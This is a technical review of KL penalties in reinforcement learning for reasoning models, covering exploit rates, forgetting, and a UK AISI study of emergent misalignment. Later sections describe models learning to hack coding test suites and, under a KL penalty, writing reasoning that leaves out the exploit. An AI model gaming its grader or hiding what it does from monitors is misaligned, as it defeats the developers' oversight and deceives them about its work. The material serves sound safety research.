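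However, the argument from checked answers is incomplete, because a rule may contain errors from the start even though it does not become less accurate as the policy changes. RL reinforces any response that passes. Hu and colleagues say that their minimal reward leaves no opportunity for hacking, which is plausible when a program compares a number with a verified answer but much less plausible for other rules. In the visual-spatial project, some responses satisfied the format rule with an empty reasoning section. After the developers added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with extra empty sections.

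Test suites can also contain errors. For Magistral, Mistral ran known solutions to programming problems against the available tests. If the solutions largely agreed with each other but none passed a test, the team assumed that the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common result. This repairs many faulty tests, but if the solutions share a mistake, the grader will reward it. A KL penalty could in principle protect against this, but a β of 0.001 would be far too weak.

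### How far long reasoning has to move

*DAPO* gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior while keeping it near its starting point, whereas training for long reasoning can change its output distribution greatly. *Magistral* adds that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty. Such divergence is expected at the usual values of β and is little evidence of what a stronger penalty would do.

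A penalty strong enough to limit an exploit would also heavily penalize other large changes to the policy. If training shifts each token by an average of 0.01 nats, the total over a 10,000-token response is 100 nats. The penalty is then 0.1 at β = 0.001 but 11 at β = 0.11, more than ten times the reward for a correct answer. No policy can score higher than the reference after the penalty if its divergence on a prompt exceeds Δ/β. If β is set to keep an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ from rising above one half, this limit is 9.2 nats, which is also the divergence needed to use the exploit every time.

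But a model can learn to solve a problem without its divergence growing with the length of the reasoning. The filtered model always passes, and its divergence is only 6.9 nats if the reference passes once in 1,000 attempts. Much of the divergence in long runs may therefore be incidental, such as changes of style spread over thousands of tokens. The penalty is a bigger obstacle on problems that the reference practically never solves. If a correct solution has a base rate of 10⁻²⁰, making it the model's usual answer takes at least 46 nats of divergence. RL would never sample that solution directly but could reach it by first learning skills on easier problems, and a strong fixed penalty would prevent that.

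*APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, similarly argues that a sampled correct answer to a very difficult problem gets a high advantage, but the KL penalty still holds its probability close to the reference policy's.

The penalty also requires memory for the reference model and compute to score every sampled response with it. Hu and colleagues add that dropping the penalty left them with fewer settings to tune and a simpler implementation. If β sets no useful limit, even a small overhead is hard to justify on safety grounds.

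### Ablations with a fixed reference

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. Training with neither gave the highest average score on two math tests and a science test, and the longest responses. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in another comparison, on a Llama 3.1 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

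Their 32-billion-parameter model remained stable through a long training run without a penalty. It scored 48.1% on the AIME 2024 math competition and 92.2% on MATH500, compared with 47.0% and 91.6% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model. This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the two projects also used different algorithms and data.

In the visual-spatial project, by contrast, training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The developers suggest this may be specific to their kind of problem.

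Such a weak penalty may still have an effect because broken text, unlike a short exploit, accumulates divergence with every token. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes about 150 times as likely as under the reference, the response has a log-ratio of 5,000 nats. A penalty in the reward with β = 0.0001 then deducts 0.5, but it deducts only 0.0009 for always using an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴. The k3 loss does much less to lower the probability of tokens that have become too likely, so this may not explain the result where developers use that loss. Still, the calculation shows how a penalty could keep a model coherent without placing a practical limit on a rare strategy.

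Evidence on general ability is also mixed. In the APO experiments, models trained without the penalty did better on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, at most training steps. Models trained with it did consistently better on general benchmarks, and their training was more stable. The APO paper concludes that dropping the penalty speeds up learning but makes the model forget earlier knowledge.

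Hu and colleagues found no such loss. Their 32B model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.3% and 55.1% for the base model. Mistral likewise reports that text-only RL without a penalty maintained or improved Magistral's performance on images, instruction following and tool calls.

A stronger penalty may not preserve general ability either. *ARMOR* measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 steps of continued training. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty targets, but reduced the forward KL much less. A high forward KL means the policy has nearly stopped producing some responses that were common under the reference, so a model can lose some of its variety and still have a low measured penalty. When the penalty was too strong, the model explored too little to learn.

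Developers also tend to use other tools to keep reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning even though DeepSeek trained it with a KL penalty. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. Mistral's early experiments produced a mix of English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added a bonus for consistent language, after which the model rarely switched. Developers can reward consistent language directly because mixing is easy to see and score, but a direct reward cannot replace the KL penalty as a guard against exploits that nobody has noticed.

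### Penalties toward the latest rollout policy

Some of the largest reported benefits come from a penalty with a different purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* tested GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) measured from the policy that generated the current batch. The model was a two-layer transformer trained from scratch and rewarded only when an entire output sequence was correct. The table shows the share of sequences with at least one mistake at the end of training.

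| Sequence length | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

The training code took several passes over each batch. In the first pass, groups whose responses all earned the same reward had no effect. By later passes, the other groups had changed the shared weights, so the penalty on the same-reward groups pulled the policy back toward the one that had generated the data. In a related test, ignoring the same-reward groups raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%.

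This kind of penalty has no effect if the code takes only one gradient step per batch, because the policy is then still identical to the one that produced the samples. Hu and colleagues trained their policy this way, which may be one reason they didn't need a penalty. The results in the table therefore support limiting the reuse of samples, but they don't show whether a fixed reference helps.

### What slows a rise at β = 0

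Without a KL penalty, how fast an exploit spreads depends on clipping, the learning rate and how many responses the run samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that PPO's limit on each update makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, even without a penalty (β = 0). The study trained policies against a learned reward and measured true quality with a separate "gold" reward model. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same regardless of β, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

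Clipping gives no protection when each batch gets only one gradient step. With more steps, the protection depends on the clipping threshold. Suppose clipping applied to the probability of the whole response, and an exploit's probability rose by the full permitted factor in every batch. Going from 1 in 10,000 to one half would take 47 batches with the common limit of 1.2, 35 with Magistral's highest limit of 1.28, and 4 with the limit of 11 from the first RL stage of R1.

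At first, a rare exploit is hard to amplify mainly because few batches contain it. With R1-Zero's 512 responses per step, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ would appear about once in 20 steps. Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, so the same exploit would appear in 56% of steps. They emphasize that their model needed only a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's pipeline, but its first 1,100 steps produced about 9 million responses, more than the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The number of sampled responses therefore measures a run's exposure to rare behaviors better than the number of steps does.

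A low learning rate makes each update smaller. Hu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for the policy, a third of DeepSeek's value, and lowered it to 3 × 10⁻⁷ over the last 100 steps for the 32B model. In the LeetCode runs by Deng and colleagues, hacking probably stayed below half of responses at a low learning rate. But if training continues for long enough, a low rate only delays a rise in such behavior.

Several features of recent recipes can amplify rare behaviors. Mistral followed DAPO in raising the upper clipping limit so that rare but useful reasoning steps could become common more quickly, but this also speeds up the spread of a rare exploit's steps. DAPO and Magistral also leave out groups in which every response earns the same reward. A group in which only an exploit passes therefore always stays in the batch, while groups full of correct solutions are dropped. In their final stage, Hu and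 colleagues trained on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. Exploits have the least competition from correct solutions on problems like these.

### Choosing a setting by grader and run length

A run is short with respect to a behavior if it will probably end before the model samples that behavior, meaning that the number of responses multiplied by the behavior's base rate is well below 1. Tests in which the behavior never appears can rarely establish this, so a developer should treat a run as long unless there is good evidence that it is short.

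| Grader | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison with verified answers | Use β = 0 and one gradient step per batch | Start with β = 0; add a β of 0.0001 to 0.001 if training becomes unstable |
| Tests or environments that may have gaps | Repair known gaps; use a weak penalty or none | Calculate β from the odds rule and try it in a pilot run; if the model cannot learn, improve the grader or the reference first |
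| Reward model or another model as judge | Tune β against a trusted measure of quality and stop when that measure falls | Divide the run into stages and check or retrain the grader after each one |

The middle row is the hardest. Suppose a coding task has a reward gap of 1 and an exploit with a suspected base rate of 10⁻⁴. Holding the exploit to 1% then requires a β of 0.22, with the penalty in the reward and measured from a fixed reference. This limits the model's KL divergence from the reference to at most about 4.6 nats on a prompt. If 10% of the reference's attempts are already correct, the share of correct solutions can rise to about 91% under the odds rule, and the pilot run has a good chance of succeeding. If only 0.1% are correct, the share can rise to only about 9%.

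In that case, lowering β until the model learns would also let training amplify the exploit. Supervised training on verified solutions, with any exploits removed from the data, is a better first step. If the developer still trains at β = 0.001, the run's safety depends on the grader, the number of responses sampled, and people reading the responses that pass.

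## How much online RL changes a model compared with supervised fine-tuning

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Several studies since 2025 suggest that online RL, which trains on samples from the current policy, keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without one. It usually changes a model's outputs less than SFT on another model's responses, and damages existing skills less. But these studies measure common behavior, averaged over many responses. An exploit that starts in 1 in 10,000 responses can become the usual response to some prompts while barely affecting the averages.

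### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with RL. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

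They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the model learned the new one. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost old skills, most sharply in math, where even small gains came with large losses. The SFT models were trained to imitate demonstrations from other models, DeepSeek-R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry.

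To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. Its old task was recognizing items of clothing, and its new task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different distributions over answers were fully correct. RL rewarded any correct answer, while one version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

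They then tested how well various measures of change predicted forgetting, using the R² of a quadratic curve (the share of the variation the curve accounts for).

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, adjusted for sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
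| Change in weights, unadjusted | 0.34 |

Forgetting followed the same curve against forward KL in RL and SFT runs, though the fit was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71). Forward KL averages over the original model's responses, so it is a natural predictor of forgetting but a poor way to detect growth in a rare behavior.

In the classifier experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the original network's, which is the filtered model for the parity task. A network trained with SFT on labels sampled from this distribution forgot even less than one trained with RL. They conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, and that RL limits forgetting because it tends to find a distribution close to the original model's.

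### Why training on current samples limits the change

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and makes failed responses less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry task. A version of RL that reinforced correct samples and ignored failures behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that learned from both good and bad responses behaved like SFT. RL's benefit therefore came from training on the model's current samples.

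Shenfeld and colleagues model RL with a pass/fail reward as two repeated steps. The first conditions the current policy on passing, which gives the closest distribution to it that always passes. The second fits the policy to that distribution. Under certain conditions, including that the policies form an exponential family and that one of them always passes, repeating these steps leads to the always-passing policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the filtered model. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

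*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result for training without a penalty. In its model, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, and it keeps the original proportions only if there is some KL penalty, however weak. The two results differ because an exact fit to the accepted responses preserves their proportions, whereas small gradient steps favor the responses the policy samples most often.

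This effect is easy to calculate for a policy that chooses among one correct program, one exploit and one failing program. On the easy programming task from earlier, gradient training without a penalty would reduce the exploit's share of accepted responses from 0.2% to 0.02% by the time the policy passes 99% of the time. On the hard task, the correct program's share would fall from 1% to 0.003%.

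### Tests on more models and tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for RL in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, then measured losses on the other tasks, on math and on two safety datasets. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on general knowledge when it learned by imitating a larger Llama model, but lost an average of 38.5 points on the others, whereas with GRPO it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing.

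Chen and colleagues' main GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate learned less but also forgot little. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to training on samples from the current model.

They also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct responses, generated once before training. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell gives the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the forward KL from the starting model. The KL appears to be a total over whole responses.

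| Method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's responses | 26.2 / 61 | 28.9 / 48 | 24.2 / 1,255 |
| SFT on the starting model's correct responses | 6.9 / 52 | 34.6 / 39 | 25.3 / 797 |
| GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 71 |

The starting model's correct responses are samples from the filtered model, yet training on them moved the model far from where it started and caused severe forgetting. A nearby target distribution is therefore not enough to keep a model close, possibly because the model was trained on at most five responses per prompt and could learn those responses instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting, so samples do not have to be perfectly up to date.

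GRPO's divergence of 71 on Countdown was much smaller than SFT's but still large in absolute terms. *GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT had the largest average KL from the base model, while GRPO's stayed low.

### What theories of forgetting assume

Using simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that whether RL forgets more than SFT depends on the shape of the policy. RL optimizes a reverse KL, which tends to concentrate a distribution on one region, while SFT optimizes a forward KL, which tends to spread it out, so RL would usually be expected to forget more. When the policy was a single curve, the reverse KL did lose more of the old behavior, 70% compared with 64%. When the policy had separate curves for old and new behavior, the reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while the forward KL lost 12% of the old behavior. But the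 reverse KL also began to forget when the new behavior was far from anything the policy already did.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a similar model mathematically. Let w be the share of the policy's responses that show the old behavior. If old and new behavior do not overlap, the SFT loss on new data contains the term ln(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest when w is zero. SFT on new data alone therefore removes the old behavior, even if the model represents it perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this.

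Their theorem for RL concerns a reverse KL toward a target that already includes a fixed share of the old behavior, so retention is part of the objective. It does not cover RL that only maximizes reward. For TTT-Discover, a reward-seeking method, they find that the policy can collapse onto the higher-reward behavior if the KL term is too weak.

SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) studies a simple classifier that can express the same answer in different styles, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". Under SFT, the classifier learns the teacher's preferred style, which shifts its boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task. RL rewards every correct style equally. If the classifier starts with no preference among styles, exact RL updates don't create one, and it makes no new errors.

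### When KL does not predict forgetting

Later studies have found a looser connection between KL and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across all the methods and tasks for which they measured both. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL did not always cause more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation came from only six runs.

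In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model retained more old skills than an SFT model, even though its outputs had moved farther from the original model's. They suggest that RL preserved more of the model's internal mechanisms. The RL model still used about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for science questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The comparison covers a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the RL run started from the SFT model instead of the original, which may help explain the larger divergence. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.

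*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) reports a small experiment showing that models can drift by nearly the same amount but forget very different amounts. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on grade-school math and tested it on two other benchmarks. One of the methods was on-policy distillation, in which a teacher continues text that the student has begun, and the teacher was the model damaged by aggressive SFT.

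| Training | Math accuracy (44.8% before) | Drift | Share of old scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.0096 | 100.1% |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 82.6% |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 95.2% |
| RL | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 99.0% |

Nie measured drift by comparing the wording of responses rather than by KL, so the result does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. It does show that SFT need not cause forgetting, since the mild SFT run learned more math than the RL run and retained the old skills at least as well.

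SFT also does better when the demonstrations suit the model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on math solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside math, but Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks and beat the RL models on a graduate-level science test. RL also caused forgetting. The same math training moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on many other tasks.

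### Sparse changes to the weights

Another argument that RL changes a model little is based on the model's weights. Mukherjee and co-authors reported in 2025 that RL mostly changes a small part of the network, and that training this part alone can match full training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes their use of one fixed threshold to decide whether a weight had changed. Most training code stores weights in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number, so a fixed threshold can overcount or undercount changed weights. With a measure that accounts for these gaps, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

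Much of this difference comes from rounding. A bfloat16 weight of 0.01 changes only if the update is larger than about 0.00003. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a typical learning rate in RL is 0.000003, which makes a step of that size ten times too small. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps can add up until the rounded weight changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes bfloat16 updates in which about 99% of weights stay the same while nearly all of the precise weights change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in the more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

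Even a truly sparse update can change behavior a lot. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive the model's outputs were to each weight before training. They proved that a weight with low sensitivity has a small expected gradient, provided the training signal is not too large. They then trained only the most sensitive 0.1% of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got 85% of full RL's improvement in math. So few weights could presumably also hold a preference for an exploit.

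RL models trained from the same base model can also differ from each other even when their weight updates are sparse. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of such models and found that their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. Averaging the weights of two RL models lowered their accuracy on grade-school math, while averaging two SFT models raised it. In another set of models, more weights changed as RL continued, so updates that are sparse early in a run may not stay sparse.

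### Whether RL only reweights what the base model can do

RL might seem less risky if it can only make existing abilities more frequent. The main evidence that this is all it does comes from comparing pass@k before and after training. Yue and co-authors reported in 2025 that RLVR models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but often fewer with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that RL has no solution to reinforce when none of the samples for a problem is correct. It proposes arranging the training problems in a curriculum to address this.

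*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. If its success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. Training on other problems may make the rare solution even less likely, and a rare exploit could disappear in the same way.

Other studies have found that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. ProRL reported this after prolonged training. Wen and co-authors found that the comparison between RL-trained and base models can change if the grader checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. Cheng and colleagues observed changes in both directions. After math training, Qwen3-14B solved fewer AIME 2024 problems in 1,024 attempts than its base model did. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model seldom solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%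 with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

Across 16 responses to each of 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model used in 17% of its responses would still be missing from 16 samples about 5% of the time.

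This dispute matters less for a rare exploit. The base model can already produce an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴, so making it the usual response requires only reweighting existing outputs.

The theory proposed by Cheng and colleagues also shows how reweighting can spread. They assume that each prompt has fixed features and that the training prompts' features do not overlap with each other. The probability of a strategy on a new prompt is then proportional to

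base probability × product over training prompts of (trained probability / base probability)^overlap

where the overlap measures how similar the new prompt's features are to those of each training prompt. Suppose an exploit rises from 10⁻⁴ to one half on one training prompt, which multiplies its odds by about 10,000. On a new prompt with an overlap of 0.5, the odds grow by the square root of that, so an exploit with the same base rate reaches 1%. With two such training prompts, it reaches one half on the new prompt, even if training never sampled a response to it.

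### When the closest solution is the exploit

Shenfeld and colleagues describe RL as preferring the solution closest to the starting model. On a task that the model can hardly solve, the closest way to earn the reward may be an exploit. On the hard programming task, the filtered model, which exploits the grader 99% of the time, has a reverse KL of 6.9 nats from the reference, compared with 11.5 nats for a policy that always solves the task.

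SFT on verified solutions would train the model toward the policy at 11.5 nats, which would change the model more than RL does and leave it behaving better. In the theory by Cheng and colleagues, SFT reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations, while RL reinforces every strategy that earns the reward. A developer can inspect the demonstrations and remove the exploits before training, but RL samples its responses during training, so the developer cannot read them in advance.

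Studies of forgetting would not detect this kind of failure. They test whether a model can still follow instructions or answer factual questions after learning a new task. A coding model could keep all those skills while learning to exploit its test suite.

### How averages hide a rare behavior

The KL figures in these studies are averages over many prompts and responses. If an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ becomes more common on only 1% of prompts and nothing else changes, it adds little to such an average, as the table shows.

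| Exploit's share on affected prompts | Reverse KL on those prompts (nats) | Forward KL on those prompts (nats) | Reverse KL averaged over all prompts (nats) | Forward KL averaged over all prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 9.06 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 0.046 |

Ordinary changes in style can add far more to the average reverse KL than an exploit at 10% does. At 0.01 nats per token, they add 10 nats to a 1,000-token response, more than 1,000 times what the exploit adds.

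The smallest divergence Chen and colleagues report for GRPO is 0.4, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general knowledge. An exploit that had come to appear in almost all responses to 1% of the prompts would account for only about a ninth of that. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, and a random sample of 100 prompts would have a 37% chance of including none of the affected ones.

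A low average KL is therefore good evidence that a model still behaves mostly as it did before, but weak evidence about any particular rare behavior. To find out whether an exploit has become more common, a developer has to sample the trained policy many times on individual prompts and compare the exploit's frequency with its base rate.

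## Judging the penalty by training runs with exploitable graders

A direct way to test a KL penalty is to train the same model at several penalty strengths with an exploit available, then compare how often each version uses the exploit. Early experiments of this kind used learned reward models as graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

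After the same number of steps, a policy trained with a KL penalty has usually moved less from the reference policy than one trained without it, so it may hack the grader less only because it is at an earlier point on the same path. A fair comparison matches the runs by divergence from the reference policy or by success on the intended task.

### Four models and three penalty strengths

In 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack some of the company's production RL environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Anthropic's models and training code are private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI),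 reproduced the experiment with open models and also varied the KL penalty.

The training runs used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competitive programming problems, filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The models in training solved fewer than 2%. Three known exploits could make the tests pass on any problem, and the system prompt described them and told the model not to use them. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the required format.

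Training used DAPO with an added KL penalty, whose weight β was 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to hack at most of these settings, though the results for the largest GPT-OSS model were inconsistent. Further runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model varied the wording of the hints and raised β as high as 0.1. Hacking appeared sooner and more consistently when the penalty was weaker.

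A single checkpoint can be misleading in these runs. One Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost zero, and then the model learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues do not know why this happens.

### What the odds rule predicts for these runs

The ceiling on the exploit rate was close to 100% at every penalty strength in the main runs. With a reward gap of 4 and β = 0.02, the odds rule multiplies an exploit's odds by exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷. Normalizing the rewards would not change the conclusion, because the normalized gap is never below 2, and a gap of 2 would still multiply the odds by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the ceiling would be 99.5% at any base rate.

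The exploits were also probably far from rare at the start, since the prompt described them. With the penalty in the reward and no normalization, holding them to 10% of responses would take a β of about 1.7 if the base rate was 1%, or 0.57 if it was 1 in 10,000. Both values are far above any the team tried.

The runs therefore support the prediction that penalties of the size common in published recipes do not stop an exploit, but they don't test a penalty that should work according to the odds rule.

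Another experiment shows that how readily a model hacks at the start affects how soon hacking takes over. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at β = 0.02 with six system prompts, which ranged from asking it to hack to telling it that hacking was misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to.

### Exploits learned from documents

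A second group of runs came closer to the case of a rare exploit. The team trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that mentioned the exploits. After a short stage of instruction tuning, the models went through the same RL, but with no hints about the exploits in the prompt. Before RL, these models hacked at a very low rate without hints, while the corresponding models not trained on the documents never did.

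With the documents alone and two random seeds per model, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The team had set β to zero for all these runs, so a KL penalty cannot explain why the GPT-OSS models didn't learn. When the team used both the documents and the hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack. With the documents alone, the GPT-OSS models had probably sampled too few successful exploits for RL to reinforce. To get any hacking in that setting, the team had needed to raise the upper clipping limit and sample larger groups.

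If these runs had used a penalty, the lack of hacking in GPT-OSS could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the penalty worked. Only a matched run without the penalty can rule out this mistake.

A control without the exploit is also useful. Golechha and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with several tests and compared each hacking model with a control trained the same way but without working exploits. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had some of the highest misalignment scores, averaging 10% to 13% after training on documents alone, but its control had also drifted slightly toward misalignment, which made the increase less certain. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged about 6%, yet its increase over the control was significant. Across the project, misalignment appeared much less consistently than hacking.

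### Hacking that the written reasoning leaves out

Models trained with the penalty at β = 0.02 still hacked, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, which the team had not expected. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates with and without the penalty, but its reasoning was much less faithful when the penalty was used. Reasoning is unfaithful here if it does not match the output, for example if it never mentions an exploit that the final program uses. The system prompt had told the model to keep its reasoning and output consistent.

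In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up with more runs, *Preliminary investigation*. UK AISI trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with and without the penalty, using three random seeds. The model's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

Applying the KL penalty only to the final output, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning in Olmo. Using another language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the output, and subtracting 0.5 points for a mismatch, removed nearly all of it, even though a successful hack earned 4 points. The model still hacked, but it stated this in its reasoning. UK AISI is unsure whether training directly on such a judgment is wise, since the model might learn to satisfy the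 judge instead of reasoning faithfully.

The researchers' main hypothesis is that the penalty suppresses reasoning about the exploit. The tests score only the program. If a model can write the exploit without thinking about it first, reasoning about it doesn't raise the score, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward what the reference policy usually writes. Consistent with this, the reasoning tokens had a much lower KL divergence from the reference when the reasoning was unfaithful, and exempting them from the penalty made the reasoning more faithful. The KL term was only 2% to 3% of the total loss, which was far too weak to stop the hacking, but it still changed how the model described the hacking.

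UK AISI also considered whether the models had memorized the three exploits, which worked on every problem. But the Olmo models trained without a penalty could have memorized them just as easily, and they still described what they were doing.

The way GRPO code applies the penalty may contribute to the effect. Suppose the reference policy reasons about an exploit in 1% of responses and uses it in 90% of those. In the rest, it reasons honestly and writes an exploit once in 10,000 times. About 99% of its exploits then follow reasoning that mentions them. Both kinds of exploit earn the same reward, so a correct penalty on the whole response would preserve this proportion at the optimum.

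GRPO's usual loss, however, penalizes each token only for its own divergence. At β = 0.02, the policy learns to exploit the grader nearly every time, even after honest reasoning, so reasoning about the exploit no longer raises the reward. The loss then pulls reasoning about the exploit back to 1% of responses, without accounting for how much less likely the reference policy is to exploit the grader after honest reasoning. Under these assumptions, the share of exploits that the reasoning mentions falls from 99% to about 1%. Repeating the experiment with the penalty in the reward would show whether this is the cause.

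The written reasoning cannot be the only evidence for judging a run. A monitor that reads it could report less hacking after a developer adds a penalty, even if the programs exploit the tests as often as before.

Removing the penalty may also have a drawback. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on the misalignment tests than those that hacked silently. This was true of models trained without a penalty and of models trained with both the penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning. UK AISI suggests that a model which reasons openly about hacking may absorb the misbehavior more deeply, although unfaithful reasoning might also make misalignment harder for the tests to detect.

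The researchers question how much this matters for commercial training. They do not know whether the leading companies use a KL penalty, and those companies' models may reason more faithfully to begin with. The three exploits were also easy and worked on every problem, whereas a developer may have filtered such exploits out of its environments. But when UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini environments with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploits without written reasoning. UK AISI argues that a company which says it does not train on its models' reasoning should also disclose indirect pressures on that reasoning, such as a KL penalty.

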